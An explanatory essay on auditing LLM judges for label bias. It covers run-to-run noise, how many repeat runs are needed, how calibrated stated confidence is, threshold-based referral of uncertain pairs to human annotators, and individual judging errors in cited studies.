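Even a perfectly repeatable judge may react to any edit, so a changed verdict after a changed label doesn't show that the label's meaning mattered. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be chance, since a majority of 20 runs isn't stable on a close pair. An auditor should therefore also make harmless changes, such as replacing one unknown name with another, and see how often those change the verdict.

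In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B favoured higher-ranked universities overall. But when it gave an accepted paper different final ratings under two university names, the lower-ranked university got the better rating 42% of the time. An auditor who tried one paper and one pair of names could easily have concluded that the judge favoured lower-ranked universities.

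An auditor who checked a single decision could also have missed the labels' effect. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels "expert" and "unknown" in their earlier study, GPT-4o went from choosing the first explanation 62 times out of 100 to choosing it 44 times, so at least 18 verdicts must have changed. If only 18 did, an auditor who swapped the labels on one randomly chosen pair would have had an 82% chance of seeing no change.

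Noise is just as much of a problem for scores. Popov found that labels typically shifted scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But when Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same text under the same filename many times, 95% of its scores fell between 0.52 below and 0.72 above their average. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range was from 0.32 below to 0.28 above. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point effect on one document would need roughly 40 runs per label with Sol, 110 with Gemini 4 Argon and 160 with Sonnet.

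Sonnet rarely changes a score by just 0.1 points. Three values, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of its scores in Popov's first study. A label mainly changes how often Sonnet gives each of its usual scores, which nobody could see from a single score.

An auditor can often afford to run one case enough times to establish whether a label affects it. Popov's 10,944 calls cost about $36, so 200 runs on a short document cost less than a dollar. The result applies only to that case, because the size and even the direction of the effect can change from one document to the next.

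### Whether the label decided this verdict

Someone who lost a comparison usually wants to know whether they would have won without the bias. Many re-runs can show that a label affects the odds, but they can't fully answer this question. Suppose they show that A wins 60% of the time with the label and 40% without it. If the label never works against the answer that carries it, the share of A's labelled wins that it caused is

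$$\frac{0.60 - 0.40}{0.60} = \frac{1}{3}$$

In the other two thirds, A would have won anyway. So even when the auditor has proved the judge is biased on this pair, the label probably didn't decide the original verdict. If the original verdict came from one run, rerunning the judge can't show what that run would have produced under a different label.

It is fairer to decide the case again without the label than to try to prove what caused the first verdict. This is also a reason not to require people to show that a bias changed their own result before anyone investigates the judge.

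### Probabilities and stated confidence

A judge's probabilities can show from a single run that a decision was close. If the judge chose A with a probability of 0.52, the verdict could easily have gone the other way. An auditor can also compare the probabilities with and without a label. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this and found small leanings that disappeared when the scores became whole numbers.

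But a probability doesn't show why the judge leans towards an answer. It can also understate the uncertainty when the judge writes its reasons first. After a long explanation of why A is better, the judge will almost certainly choose A, even if it could just as easily have argued for B. Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated their expected ratings with the review's comments held fixed, so those ratings leave out any effect that different comments would have had. They reported just the final ratings for the two models available only through a company's service.

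The simplest measures of confidence are also too high. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared several of them with the majority verdicts of human annotators. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on a set of chatbot answers:

| Measure of confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
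| Probability of the verdict | 21.7 points | 64% |
| Confidence that the judge states | 21.5 points | 55% |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 points | 72% |

GPT-4 Turbo matched the majority about 72% of the time. The gap of nearly 22 points between its stated confidence and that rate implies an average confidence of about 94%. Its confidence was little better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, and the confidence of the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B was no better than chance.

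The last row shows the researchers' own method. They show the judge a few examples of one person's preferences and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with examples from other people. Each set of examples simulates a different annotator, and confidence is high if the verdicts agree. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better, but an auditor would have to check this against human labels before relying on it.

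### Sending uncertain pairs to people

Confidence is more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept than for checking a single verdict. Jung and colleagues let the judge decide only when its confidence $c(x)$ on a pair $x$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. A cheap judge goes first and passes the pairs it is unsure about to a stronger one. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a developer can send the pair to a person.

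They choose the threshold using a labelled set. They start with a very high threshold and use the pairs above it to calculate an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people. They then lower the threshold step by step, stopping before this limit exceeds the rate they will accept. For example, if they want 90% agreement and accept a 10% risk that the procedure fails, then with 100 labelled pairs above the threshold, five disagreements are acceptable and six are too many.

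The resulting guarantee is

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of disagreement. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky labelled set. With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena pairs, the system decided 63.2% of them and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% when it had to decide every pair.

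Guaranteeing at least 85% expected agreement with people is better than trusting every verdict, but the 85% is an average over the pairs that the system decides, so agreement in a small subgroup could be much lower. The guarantee is also the same for a verdict that barely passes the threshold as for one far above it. For any single verdict, it means only that the verdict belongs to a batch in which at least 85% are expected to match human verdicts.

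The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues moderately violated this assumption by setting the threshold with answers from one group of models and testing it on answers from different models. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time.

Referral should still reduce some kinds of bias, because it removes many close calls from the judge, and a label's small influence would matter most on those. On the pairs that the system declined to decide, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the others. But the two answers in a pair differed in length by about the same amount in both groups, so the system showed no sign of referring more of the pairs on which a length bias might matter.

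A label can also affect which pairs the judge refers to a person. If the judge would choose A with a probability of 0.70 when neither answer has a label, and the threshold is 0.80, it should refer the pair. Adding the label that multiplies the odds by 2.25 to A raises that probability to 0.84, and the judge declares A the winner. Adding it to B instead lowers A's probability to 0.51, and the pair still goes to a person. A good answer with the label therefore wins automatically, while an equally good one without it waits for a human decision. An audit that checked only the judge's own verdicts would miss this difference.

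### What one case can establish

A single case can prove that a fault exists if someone can check the answer. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, acting as the judge, correctly calculated the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant right.

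GPT-4 got the correct answer, $280, when it received the question without the two answers, so the wrong answer had probably misled it when it judged the pair. The researchers' test on ten mathematics questions supported this explanation.

Another example exposed a fault in how the researchers set up the comparison. A user asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into activities for children, then asked for a detailed plan for the second one. The first assistant correctly planned its own second idea, which was based on a painting by Salvador Dalí. GPT-4 marked it down for not writing about the *Mona Lisa*, which was the other assistant's second idea. The researchers had put the two parts of the conversation in separate prompts, and GPT-4 mixed up which assistant had proposed which idea. Showing both complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced such mistakes. An agreement rate could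 have shown that GPT-4 judged answers to follow-up questions badly, but finding the reason required reading the case.

Someone who finds a fault can also correct the decision. The assistant that wrote about Dalí should get credit for following the instruction. In the bookshop case, both totals are wrong, so the second assistant should not keep its win.
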